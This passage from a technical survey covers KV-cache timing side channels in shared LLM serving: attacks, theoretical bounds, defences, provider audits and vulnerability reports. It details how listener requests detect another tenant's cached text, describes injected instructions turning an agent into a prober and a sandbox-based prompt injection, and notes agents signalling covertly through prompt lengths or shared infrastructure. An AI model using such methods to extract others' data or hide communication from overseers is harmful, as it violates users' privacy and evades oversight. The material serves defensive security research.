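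This is the same guess-and-check procedure as in the timing attacks, but the attacker checks the guesses on their own computer. Rate limits and cache expiry cannot stop it, and the attacker can check each token separately even if the engine reuses only whole blocks.

A copy of the cache therefore needs the same protection as the prompt. Luo and colleagues say that services almost always store and transfer caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the model down. The risk extends to every place a cache is copied, including the ordinary server memory that holds paused agents' caches.

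### What changes for agents

An attacker who knows the tool descriptions shared by an agent product's sessions already knows the long opening of each prompt. A cache hit on that opening alone shows only that someone is using the product, but the user's own request may come next, so the attacker can start guessing there.

Later parts of a session are much harder to recover. To test a guess about the latest tool result by ordinary prefix matching, an attacker would have to reproduce everything before it exactly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median step, the model reused about 119,000 tokens from the cache and read 875 new ones.

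Agents keep their text in the cache for longer. In the traces behind *CacheWise*, the median session lasted 36 minutes, and each new step refreshes the earlier text if it is still cached. An extraction attack could therefore have much more time than the five minutes in the *InputSnatch* test. But long sessions may also push each other's text out of the cache, and no experiment has shown which effect matters more.

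Efforts to speed up agents could also bring back the signal that PromptPeek relies on. *CacheWise* proposes giving priority to requests that have more of their text already in the cache, a rule similar to the one Wu and colleagues exploited.

Retrieved documents are usually safe from ordinary prefix probes because private instructions or conversation come before them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a 300-token document in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*. Guessing the document correctly saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also knew the text before it, but only 0.06 milliseconds when the attacker had that text wrong.

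Some newer caches, such as LMCache with its document-blending feature, can reuse a document wherever it appears in a prompt, which restores the timing signal. In a test with 16,000 tokens of context, the first token took an average of 7,656 milliseconds when the document was in the cache and 8,120 when it was not. The difference was statistically significant over 30 measurements, but a single probe could easily mislead. Sun and colleagues also report extracting the private text before a document, with success rates of up to 100% when that text had few possible values.

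Sun and Xiao point out that instructions hidden in a web page or file could turn an agent into an attacker that probes other requests in its own account, even if the provider does not share the cache between accounts. When they tested an attacker inside the victim's account, it picked the right prompt from eight candidates in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. This result is much weaker than those from single servers, but it came from a system with several copies of the model, which is closer to how a large service works.

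The recovery rates for PromptPeek, *InputSnatch* and the attacks on cache contents come from chats, forms and prompt collections, not agent sessions. Zhu and colleagues note that chat datasets such as LMSYS-Chat-1M lack the long sequences of tool calls that coding agents produce. Code and tool output might be easier to guess than conversation because they follow fixed formats, or harder because they contain random identifiers and file contents. Zhu and colleagues removed the text from their published traces to protect privacy, so researchers can use those traces to measure how long caches last but not how predictable their contents are. The *CacheWise* traces include instructions and tool results, so they could be used to measure predictability, though they come from a single laboratory.

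## What theory proves about hiding shared work, and what defences cost

The attacks on shared caches raise the question of whether a provider could keep sharing the cache but hide the time that sharing saves. Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem for decades. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program on private data so that it cannot pass the data to outsiders. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can also signal through things not meant for communication, such as its effect on the computer's load. Lampson also notes that a customer whose data leaks will generally see no sign of it.

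Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, a formal condition that rules out such signals. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it in terms of actions and outputs: one party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees later. For a system without randomness, let w be any sequence of actions by all users, and let w − A be the same sequence without A's actions. A does not interfere with B if

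output to B after w = output to B after (w − A), for every w.

A serving engine with shared batches cannot meet this condition, because any request from A can lengthen B's steps. Sun and Xiao therefore use a narrower condition in *Where the Savings Go*. It allows B to notice how much work A sends, but nothing B observes may depend on which text of a given length A sent.

### Measuring a leak

Sun and Xiao compare two worlds. In the hit world, the victim has sent a certain text, so it is in the cache. In the miss world, the victim has sent an equally long text that nobody else uses. The attacker sends a probe containing the first text and then examines everything its own accounts receive, including the timing, content and billing of later requests. The one-shot advantage measures how well a single probe distinguishes the worlds:

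advantage = P(attacker answers "cached" in the hit world) − P(attacker answers "cached" in the miss world).

An attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The approval-setting attack's balanced accuracy of 94.17% would be an advantage of 2 × 0.9417 − 1 = 0.88. A system leaks at most ε if no attacker within the provider's rate limits can get an advantage above ε, whatever the other tenants are doing. At ε = 0, the attacker's observations have the same probabilities in both worlds.

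A limit on the attacker's advantage in this yes-or-no test also limits how well the attacker can guess an unknown text. Suppose a form field has ten equally likely values of equal length, each filling whole cache blocks, and the advantage is at most 0.1. Sun and Xiao prove the attacker guesses the value correctly with probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.28. The factor of 2 comes from comparing two values in two steps, first replacing one with random text and then the random text with the other. The result assumes that the provider uses the text only for cache lookups, so it does not cover semantic caches or content filters.

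### Where the saved time goes

Earlier defences tried to make a cache hit take as long as a miss. This hides the time saved on the request that hit the cache, but requests queued behind it are still served sooner. In the first section's scheduling example, session C received its first token a step early because the engine had already cached part of B's prompt.

Sun and Xiao measured how a cache hit affects the requests queued behind it, using vLLM, an 8-billion-parameter model and one L40S GPU that was otherwise idle. When a probe hit 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The engine never idles while work is waiting, so each queued request moves forward by the full time the hit saves.

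An attacker can therefore detect the hit from its own later requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners. Each listener contains unrelated text and asks for one output token. By choosing the listeners' lengths, the attacker can turn even a very short hit into a large delay. For example, if the engine processes up to 2,048 tokens per step, the attacker could send a probe with a 16-token text that may be cached and 1,000 new tokens, followed by three listeners of 1,048, 2,048 and 2,048 tokens.

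| Step | If the text is cached | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | probe 1,000, listener 1 1,048 | probe 1,016, listener 1 1,032 |
| 2 | listener 2 2,048 | listener 1 16, listener 2 2,032 |
| 3 | listener 3 2,048 | listener 2 16, listener 3 2,032 |
| 4 | nothing | listener 3 16 |

Without the hit, 16 tokens spill into the next step each time, so every listener finishes one step later. In an experiment with eight listeners, a 16-token hit made the first seven finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier. The last finished only about 30 milliseconds earlier, because its extra step contains very little work. Timing the listeners gave the attacker an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 from the probe's own response time.

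### Reading a hit on a busy engine

Other tenants' requests change what each step contains, so the attacker can no longer rely on fixed delays. It can still see where one step ends and the next begins, because listeners that finish in the same step receive their tokens together. The attacker sends a burst of listeners, then the probe, then more listeners. It uses the first listeners to measure how many of its tokens fit in a step and predict where the next boundaries should fall. If the probe's text was not cached, the engine has more work, and the boundaries fall earlier than predicted among the listeners sent after the probe.

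Shorter texts need finer measurements and so more requests. The researchers used 20 requests for a text of 4,096 tokens, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. The attacker must send them quickly, because someone else's request arriving in the middle could spoil the measurement. With the engine at half capacity and receiving 2.27 other requests a second, an attacker testing a 1,024-token text must send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds to have an 80% chance of no interruption. If the provider enforces its limits second by second, the attacker needs either a limit of about 3,000 requests a minute or several accounts.

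Sun and Xiao replayed public conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud while they ran the attack. When load was at most half of capacity, a single probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Their first design had advantages of only 0.50 to 0.94 on 256-token texts. They fixed the design, reran the experiment and then repeated it with every setting frozen. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the engine had dropped the victim's text from its cache.

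Even when an attack has a high advantage, most of its positive answers can be wrong if few of the candidate texts are in the cache. The false-positive rate was below 0.61% at 95% confidence, so if one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, as few as 14% of positive answers may be correct. The attack therefore suits someone with a short list of likely texts better than someone searching through thousands.

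The advantage also depends on the deployment. With two or four copies of the engine behind a router that favours the copy with a matching cache, the advantage for 4,096-token texts was 0.90 to 0.98. With four copies and a router that ignored the cache, a single probe for a 1,024-token text achieved an advantage of at most 0.11, since it usually reached the wrong copy. Honest requests would miss the cached text just as often, so this routing gives up much of the benefit of sharing. Larger step budgets also make short texts harder to detect. On a GPU where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. The researchers did not attack a commercial service, where an outsider would not know the budget or routing.

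### Why a visible benefit is a signal

A tenant sees only the service's answers, their timing, usage reports and bills. If another tenant's cached text makes its requests faster or cheaper, it can use that difference as evidence that the text was cached. Hiding the cache hit completely therefore means giving the tenant no speedup or discount from it.

Sun and Xiao turn this into a bound. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text that a tenant would like to reuse. Replace the text with random tokens in one of those accounts, then in the next, until none of them has it. If the system leaks at most ε, each replacement changes the probability of anything the tenant might observe by at most ε, so all k together change it by at most kε. If the tenant measures its benefit on a scale of length R, then

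average gain ≤ R × k × ε.

For example, suppose a request times out after 10 seconds, five other accounts have sent the text, and the allowed leakage is 0.001. Sharing can reduce the tenant's average latency by at most 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05 seconds. At zero leakage, sharing can't reduce it at all, however the provider arranges accounts or schedules work.

The bound is weak for popular text. If 1,000 accounts send the same system prompt, the same calculation allows a gain of 10 seconds, which is no restriction in practice. An engine could therefore in principle share very common text with little leakage, for example by waiting until a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. But Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker with enough accounts can send the text from all of them until the engine starts to share it. If the attacker also knows when the victim sends its request, it can place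 listeners around that request and detect the victim's own hit.

### What perfect hiding would take

Perfect hiding is possible in theory, and Sun and Xiao describe how to do it. The provider runs a simulated copy of the scheduler that treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss. The real engine follows this schedule step by step:

1. The simulation chooses the next batch and gives the step a fixed duration, long enough for the full work without the shared cache.
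2. The real engine runs the same batch but skips the tokens it can take from other tenants' cached blocks.
3. It waits until the simulated step ends.
4. It releases the answers, usage reports and bills at the simulated times.

Tenants then see exactly what they would have seen with separate caches. The proof assumes a single copy of the engine, perfectly timed releases and real steps that never overrun their simulated durations. Errors must also appear at the simulated times, and each answer must depend only on its own request, which requires batch-invariant kernels.

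Only the provider benefits. The engine serves no more requests than before, because it spends the saved time waiting. The provider may save some energy, but only if it locks the GPU's clock speed. Otherwise, the GPU runs the next steps faster after being idle, which reveals the pause.

The engine also has to wait longer than the work it skipped would have taken, because nobody knows exactly how long that is. It must allow for the slowest plausible duration in every step that might contain a hit, even if no hit occurs. Sun and Xiao prove that methods that only pause the engine or hold back answers cannot avoid this extra waiting when the engine is constantly reading prompts. A 1,024-token hit saves about 68 milliseconds once, while the extra waiting accumulates for as long as the engine stays busy. The accumulated waiting equals that saving after about 50 seconds if the provider can predict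 step times to within 0.13% of a full step, and after about 0.4 seconds if the uncertainty is 16%.

A small experiment showed how precise the timing has to be. The researchers ran the model's matrix multiplications at fixed intervals, with some spare time in each step. With 2% spare time, an attacker still had an advantage of 0.55, and with 5% it could read nothing. But in a repeat of the experiment, the advantage was between 0.19 and 0.57 at three of the four amounts of spare time tested, including 5%. The answers came slightly late by an amount that depended on how long the GPU had been idle, and the difference averaged about ten millionths of a second.

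### Separate caches and the reuse they give up

Salting avoids these difficulties if every tenant has a different secret salt, because tenants then share no cached text and a probe can never match another tenant's blocks. vLLM added an optional salt after a publicly registered vulnerability report about timing leaks, according to *CacheSolidarity*.

Addagada's proposed system, KVGov, computes each tenant's salt from the tenant's identity and a key that only the server holds. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. The main drawback is lost reuse, which Addagada did not measure.

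In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown from giving each user a separate cache. Compared with full sharing, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on Llama-2-70B. In a test with multi-turn chats, the increase was 50.41% on Qwen3-235B and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. The slowdown depends heavily on how much text users have in common. In the three datasets they examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

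None of these measurements used agent sessions, where the relative overhead may be lower. Most of the text that a coding agent reuses at each step is probably its own session's history. Giving each session its own salt would preserve this reuse and mainly prevent sessions from reusing the opening text they share. That loss would matter more for short sessions and for agents that start many subagents.

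Addagada also proposes adding the salt later, where the prompt stops following a shared template. Everyone could then reuse the template, while the rest of the prompt would stay private. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing for a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, and 63% for a 1,500-token template. These estimates are calculated from other measurements, and current engines do not offer the feature. Addagada argues that the template reveals nothing because it is the same for every tenant who uses it, but an attacker can still learn that someone has used it recently. This may matter if only one company has that template.

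Sun and Xiao recommend salting but warn that a provider can separate only the accounts it knows about. A reseller may serve hundreds of customers through one account, and a company may run agents for several teams that should not see each other's work. Only the reseller or the company knows which requests belong to which customer or team, so it has to supply a different salt for each one.

### Sharing only text that seems harmless

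Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, tries to recover some of the lost reuse by separating sensitive text from the rest. Every new cache block starts out private. SafeKV then uses fixed patterns to find items such as telephone numbers, and a 1-billion-parameter model to check for less obvious personal information. It refers uncertain cases to the main model, which happened for fewer than 8% of requests. It shares only blocks that pass these checks.

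In the multi-turn chat test, this reduced the added time to first token from 50.41% to 11.74% on Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34.28% on DeepSeek-R1. Throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. Chu and colleagues prefer this approach to delaying hits because some cache misses take very long. To make hits look like misses, a provider would have to delay many of them by nearly as much and would lose most of the benefit of caching.

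The checks take computing time too. *CacheSolidarity* tested its own version of SafeKV, whose code was not public, with the small checking model on the same GPU as the main model. The check took 2.6 seconds on average, and the engine sometimes dropped text from the cache before it was approved for sharing. SafeKV performed much better when the checking model had its own GPU.

*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed PromptPeek, divides prompts more finely. It removes individual sensitive words and shares the stretches of at least 128 tokens between them, wherever they appear in a later prompt. A token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the engine recomputes them for a quarter of the reused tokens to preserve answer quality. Finding matches in a 10,000-token prompt took 8.3 milliseconds.

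On three collections of documents and meeting transcripts, reuse cut the time to first token by a factor of 2.4 to 4.5. This probably overstates the benefit in practice. Before each measured request, Wu and colleagues sent an almost identical one in which only the sensitive words differed, so a large match was nearly always available. The baseline also had no reuse at all, although tenants with separate caches would still have reuse within their own. Quality scores did not change on one collection and fell by 0.02 on the other two, from 0.25 and 0.30.

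A simulated attacker with unlimited probes directly recovered none of the words that the detector had marked, because the design keeps marked words out of the shared cache. The attacker could sometimes infer them from the surrounding text, exactly in 2.2% of cases and approximately in 6.4%. Sensitive words that the detector misses don't have this protection, and direct recovery increased when the researchers deliberately introduced missed words.

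Sun and Xiao object that both systems leave shared text as easy to detect as before, and that detecting even harmless text can reveal something private. For example, *CACHEPRUNE*'s strictest setting keeps everything the user writes private and shares only system prompts and retrieved documents, but which documents are retrieved depends on the user's question. Sun and Xiao tested this with a question-answering system that retrieved passages from Wikipedia. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question had a 25% chance of guessing the right passage from four candidates, but picked it in 97% of cases when the engine was idle and 85% when it ran at half capacity.

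SafeKV's second safeguard monitors reuse for suspicious patterns and makes the affected block private again. In a test with repeated probes, it eventually reduced the attacker's accuracy to that of guessing. It acts too late to stop an attacker who needs only one probe.

### Stopping reuse after the first match

*CacheSolidarity* records which user created each cache block, without judging whether the text is sensitive. When a second user's prompt matches part of the first user's text, the engine reuses the matching blocks but flags the point where the two prompts diverge. If a third user's prompt matches the first user's beyond that point, the engine does not reuse any blocks past the flag. An attacker who guesses one name after another in the same template would therefore trigger the flag and learn nothing from later guesses.

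Compared with separate caches, this defence increased reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%. The additional work took 0.007 milliseconds per request. The researchers proved a form of noninterference that doesn't cover secrets in the first cache block or a correct guess that is the first reuse by another user. In tests on four prompt collections, about 4% of prompts with secrets remained unprotected. The researchers say only full isolation is reliable where security must be absolute.

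An attacker can use the second exception to run a membership test. Sun and Xiao ran the public code and detected the first match with an advantage of 0.979 to 0.983. They also found that the flags leak information. A victim's request can leave a flag that shortens a later match, and the attacker can measure how much of its probe the engine reused. That measurement gave an advantage of 0.973 to 0.981, after they fixed a bug that left old flags on recycled blocks. The proof does not rule out this leak because it compares only cache states with identical flags.

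A switch meant to save work could weaken *CacheSolidarity* further. It can turn protection off when hits and misses take similar times, as they often do on a busy engine, measured by the requests' own time to first token. In Sun and Xiao's experiments at a quarter and half of capacity, that measure gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text, while the listeners gave at least 0.98. The engine could therefore turn protection off when an attacker can still detect a hit. Sun and Xiao could not test this because the public code lacks the switch.

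### Adding noise

Random delays let every tenant keep using a fully shared cache. KVGov adds them to salting, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In Addagada's simulation, where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss 50, these delays alone cut the success rate of a PromptPeek-style attack from 100% to less than 1%. They had no effect on a simulated *InputSnatch* attack, which assumed that the attacker could observe cache hits directly.

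Listeners make the noise much less useful. The attacker can arrange for a hit to shift their responses by a whole step, and it can average over many of them. Suppose the attacker has k listeners in the step before the probe's and k in the step after it, a hit shifts the second group by s, and every response has independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Leaving out the engine's own variation, Sun and Xiao prove that

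advantage ≥ 2Φ(s / (2√(2σ²/k))) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a shift of 156 milliseconds, noise of 20 milliseconds and only one listener on each side, the advantage is already 0.994. More listeners make it higher.

In experiments with replayed traffic, the attacker kept an advantage of at least 0.987 under KVGov's noise at up to half of capacity. With a different type of random delay, the provider would have to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle engine. Cache hits saved only about 10 to 312 milliseconds per listener, so tenants would lose far more time to the delays than the cache saves them.

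### What the proofs leave out

The theorems assume that the duration of a step depends on the number and length of the requests but not on their content. Mixture-of-experts models break this assumption because the text determines which experts run. A provider could therefore follow the construction for perfect hiding and still leak information through differences in step duration. The attack still works on such models, and Sun and Xiao reached an advantage of at least 0.948 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite at up to half of capacity.

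The attacker in the proofs has only ordinary accounts, so the results do not cover a program that runs on the GPU and times its turns, watches memory traffic or flips bits. The researchers also have not proved that their construction works with several copies of the engine, and they have not measured the attack when those copies share one store of cached text.

Some models create another leak. Qwen3.5-9B combines two kinds of attention, and vLLM has to save an extra intermediate state for one of them. If another account has already cached the same opening, vLLM may split the prompt at that point to save the state. The request then takes 11 to 25 milliseconds longer, even though it reuses nothing.

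The proofs also hold only if the victim's answers have a fixed length and its later requests do not depend on the content of those answers. Agents normally violate both conditions. A secret in an agent's context can therefore change how much work the agent sends and when. Other tenants may notice the change in load even if every tenant has its own cache. Sun and Xiao explicitly exclude this channel from their analysis.

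Two cooperating agents can still communicate through the lengths of their prompts, as B and C did in the first section. Salting does not affect this signal. The construction for perfect hiding also leaves it in place, because the simulated schedule depends on the length of every prompt. Lampson described this channel, a program's effect on the system's load, in 1973.

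## What audits and incidents show about deployed services

The experiments described so far mostly ran on the researchers' own servers. They show how sharing can fail, but not how often it fails in the services people use. Evidence about those services comes from tests by outsiders, providers' documentation, and reports of flaws and incidents.

### Testing services for a shared cache

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial providers reused one customer's cached text for another. They ran the tests in September and early October 2024, using ordinary accounts.

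The audit compares two sets of response times. For the first set, one account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For the second set, the second account sends a new random prompt. The accounts request only one output token each time, so the response time is the time to first token. If the provider does not reuse text between the accounts, both sets should follow the same distribution.

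The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible time, the test calculates the share of responses in each set that had arrived by then, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the first set and 20% of the second arrived within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that time would be 40 percentage points. The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, that requires a gap of roughly 28 percentage points.

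The audit found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared the cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI and Azure did so only for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reused text only within an organisation, as their documentation said.

A positive result is strong evidence, because two random prompts almost never begin alike. A negative result is much weaker. DeepSeek's usage reports confirmed that its service was reusing text, but the response times showed no difference, so the audit did not detect the cache. (The usage reports also supported DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate.)

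Routing can also hide a shared cache. If a provider spreads requests at random over four servers with separate caches, then after one request from the first account, only about a quarter of the second account's probes would find the text cached, and the measured gap would be at most about 0.25. The researchers repeated the test with 5 and then 25 requests from the first account. The embedding services of OpenAI and Azure showed sharing only after 25 requests, and a real victim would rarely send the same text that often. The audit timed only the probes, so it could also miss a provider that delayed its responses to cache hits but let the requests queued behind them start sooner.

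Gu and colleagues detected caching well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but their accuracy fell to chance as prompts became very short. They also tried to extract text token by token but could not reliably detect one additional cached token, so the audit does not show that an outsider could have read customers' prompts.

The researchers also noticed that when OpenAI's embedding service reused cached text, each number in its result usually differed from the normal value by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001. They suspect that the cache stored numbers less precisely. While unrelated customers shared that cache, one customer's request could slightly change another's result.

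The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

### Providers' current rules

OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Microsoft's Azure documentation all rule out sharing between unrelated customers, but they define the boundary differently.

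| Provider | Who can share a cache | How long cached text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | On GPT-5.6 and later, at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher fee; at most 24 hours |
| Anthropic | One workspace, or one organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | 5 minutes since last use, or 1 hour for a higher fee |
| Microsoft (Azure) | One subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity; up to 24 hours with extended retention |

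On 5 February 2026, Anthropic introduced cache isolation by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. A company can use it to keep its legal department's cached text separate from that of other teams, for example. According to Sun and Xiao, Fireworks cites timing attacks as its reason for isolating caches.

Anyone with access to the same organisation or workspace can detect a cache hit without timing responses, because OpenAI and Anthropic report in each response how many tokens came from the cache. The matching rules make it hard to recover unknown text, however. On GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI reuses only prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens that end at a set point, normally the end of a message. An attacker would have to guess a whole message correctly before seeing a hit, whereas in the SGLang experiments an attacker could guess one token at a time. Someone who already has a document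 can still check whether a colleague has sent it.

Cached text also lasts longer than it used to. OpenAI once said it always removed cached text within an hour of its last use. Longer retention helps agents that pause for a person's approval, but it gives an attacker more time to probe. OpenAI customers cannot clear the cache themselves. Anthropic says it holds cached data in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires.

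These rules come from the providers' own statements. The 2024 audit supports only rules that existed then, and it cannot show that a company enforces its current rules without error.

### Resellers that merge their customers

These rules alone do not separate customers who share a reseller's account. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have seen request-forwarding companies merge their clients' identities in production. The document summariser that Song and colleagues attacked worked the same way.

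OpenAI lets an application attach a key to each customer's requests, which separates the customers' caches. According to its documentation, this helps prevent one user from probing for another's text. The key is optional and can raise the bill, because on most of OpenAI's newer models, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back costs 0.1 times.

Suppose a reseller has 100 customers who all use the same long system prompt, and each sends ten requests while the prompt is cached. With one shared cache, the reseller pays for one write and 999 reads, or 1.25 + 99.9 = 101 times the normal price of the prompt. With separate keys, it pays for 100 writes and 900 reads, or 125 + 90 = 215 times. If each customer sent only one request, the figures would be about 11 and 125. A reseller therefore has less financial reason to share a cache among customers for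 agents, which send many requests per session, than for services that answer single questions.

A reseller's customers usually cannot check which choice it made. They may not see the provider's usage reports or know which company runs the model.

### Flaws in serving engines

A programming error can cause an engine to mix up tenants' data even when its rules are right. Public advisories for open-source engines such as vLLM and SGLang show what kinds of error occur, but large providers may run different software.

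One group of flaws affects the labels that identify cached text. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reports that vLLM computed these labels with Python's built-in hash function. A change in Python 3.12 made the results more predictable. An attacker who knew a prompt that others used could look for a different prompt with the same label and send it first. vLLM would then process the victim's request using keys and values computed from the attacker's text. The victim would get a wrong answer, but the attacker would not see the victim's data.

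CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's advisory, estimates that such a collision would happen by accident once per trillion requests with a cache of 50,000 messages. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2, and MITRE lists no known exploitation.

Similar problems then appeared in image labels. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes image labels in vLLM that were not distinct enough, so an attacker could plant false cache entries. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), LMCache shortened its labels for images and similar inputs to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 labels. If labels are spread evenly, about 300 images give an even chance that two share a label. GitLab describes an attack as difficult and possible only from the local machine, but the proposed fix was still awaiting approval in July 2026. VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning* contains a report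 that SGLang's labels for such inputs leave out the tenant, so the label does not prevent reuse between tenants.

Other flaws arise when the engine reuses memory without clearing it. In April 2026, Zyz3366 reported in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* that vLLM gave new requests cache blocks that still held an earlier request's data. Zyz3366 warned that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another's answer and, as evidence, described answers that changed completely between runs even though the engine always chose the most likely token.

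The fix suggests a narrower problem. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* reproduces the programmer's comment, which concerns the unused slots at the end of a partly filled block. The model gives these slots a weight of zero, which cancels ordinary leftover numbers. But zero times infinity is not a valid number, so a leftover infinite or invalid value can corrupt the whole calculation. That would explain the changing answers without any text passing between users. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-7141 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists the impact on confidentiality as low.

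OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) describes a related flaw in how vLLM unpacked models in the GGUF file format. The engine reserved memory for a full result but filled only part of it, leaving old GPU data in the rest. LeftoverLocals also exposed uncleared memory, but because of a fault in the GPUs rather than the engine.

The flaw most closely related to isolation within a shared batch became public in August 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), a vLLM routine could read another user's data from the same batch and return part or all of that user's result. The routine finds each row by multiplying its number by its width. If the product is too large for the space reserved for it, it wraps round to a small number that points to another user's row.

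A rough calculation suggests that this would rarely happen with default settings. An unsigned 32-bit integer wraps at about 4.3 billion. With one row per token and 28,672 values per row, which is typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, triggering the error would take about 150,000 tokens in one engine step. The default budgets in the first section go up to 16,384 tokens. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality but a difficult attack. It lists affected versions back to 0.1.0, apparently because the record does not identify when the error entered the code. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.27.0.

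An engine can also let one client interrupt another's session. vuln.today describes an October 2026 flaw in SGLang that let any client stop other users' requests by giving its own request a very short identifier and then disconnecting. If an operator ran an agent and its monitor on the same affected engine, a client could have stopped both at once.

### Where separation failed in known incidents

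In the best-documented cases of users seeing other people's data, the fault was outside the accelerator. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library for Redis, a database that held user information. According to Rambler's *Пользователи DeepSeek начали видеть чужие переписки с ИИ*, a Russian news report, OpenAI suspended the service during the fix. The same report mentions a Meta AI feature that led some users to publish their own chats by accident, which was a fault in the interface.

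OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes another failure, a vulnerability in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers found that weaker models could extract hidden reasoning, passwords and access keys from encrypted blocks. Public logs exposed thousands of private items this way.

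Separation between agent sessions can also fail in the sandboxes where their tools run, because those sandboxes may share services. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) reposts a September 2026 report by the security company Check Point on the containers that run code for ChatGPT. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other directly, but all could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that one account's container could leave data on that service for another account's container to read.

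In a demonstration, Check Point used this to pass hidden instructions to a victim's agent. While answering an ordinary question, the agent fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it for the attacker. The victim first had to use a prompt or open a shared conversation the attacker had prepared. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* reports that the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report, and that OpenAI confirmed it had retired the service.

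*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through shared infrastructure.

The cause of the DeepSeek reports of May 2026 is harder to identify. Users said on Chinese social media that the web version showed them fragments of strangers' conversations when they turned on its fast mode, turned off web search and entered a command. Rambler says that journalists could not reproduce the problem and that DeepSeek had not commented. A mixed-up batch or cache could produce such text, but so could a fault in the website. The model may also have invented the conversations, since language models can write convincing fictional dialogue.

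### Tracing planted secrets

A study by the security company Dragos looked for leaks instead of waiting for users to notice them. According to Techno-Science, the researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique false secret, such as a web address, a test credential or an access key. The researchers then watched for anyone using the secrets.

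Researchers found signs of compromise at three or more companies that host models. Intruders took credentials from the researchers' requests and tried to use them, in several cases within hours. Other leaks may have come from resellers that kept logs. Some hosts in the United States passed requests on to other organisations, including some in China, where someone opened a planted link 24 days after the researchers sent it. Someone also opened links days after the researchers sent them with a "zero retention" setting, which is supposed to prevent storage.

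The explanations offered for these leaks involve compromised hosts, logging and forwarding. None requires a fault in how sessions share an accelerator. This suggests that customers worried about stolen prompts should first check which companies handle their prompts.

But the study could hardly have detected a timing leak. An attacker who probes a cache has to guess a text before confirming it, and nobody can realistically guess a long random web address. An attacker who learned only that someone had sent a known document would not have used any planted secret. A batch error like the August vLLM flaw could have delivered a secret to another customer, but the researchers would have noticed only if that customer tried to use it. The study is therefore weak evidence of what share of all leaks comes from the accelerator.

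### Why accelerator leaks would rarely come to light

People noticed the known incidents because they saw a stranger's text or someone used a stolen credential. A timing attack produces neither sign, because the attacker sends ordinary requests from its own accounts and the victim's answers stay the same.

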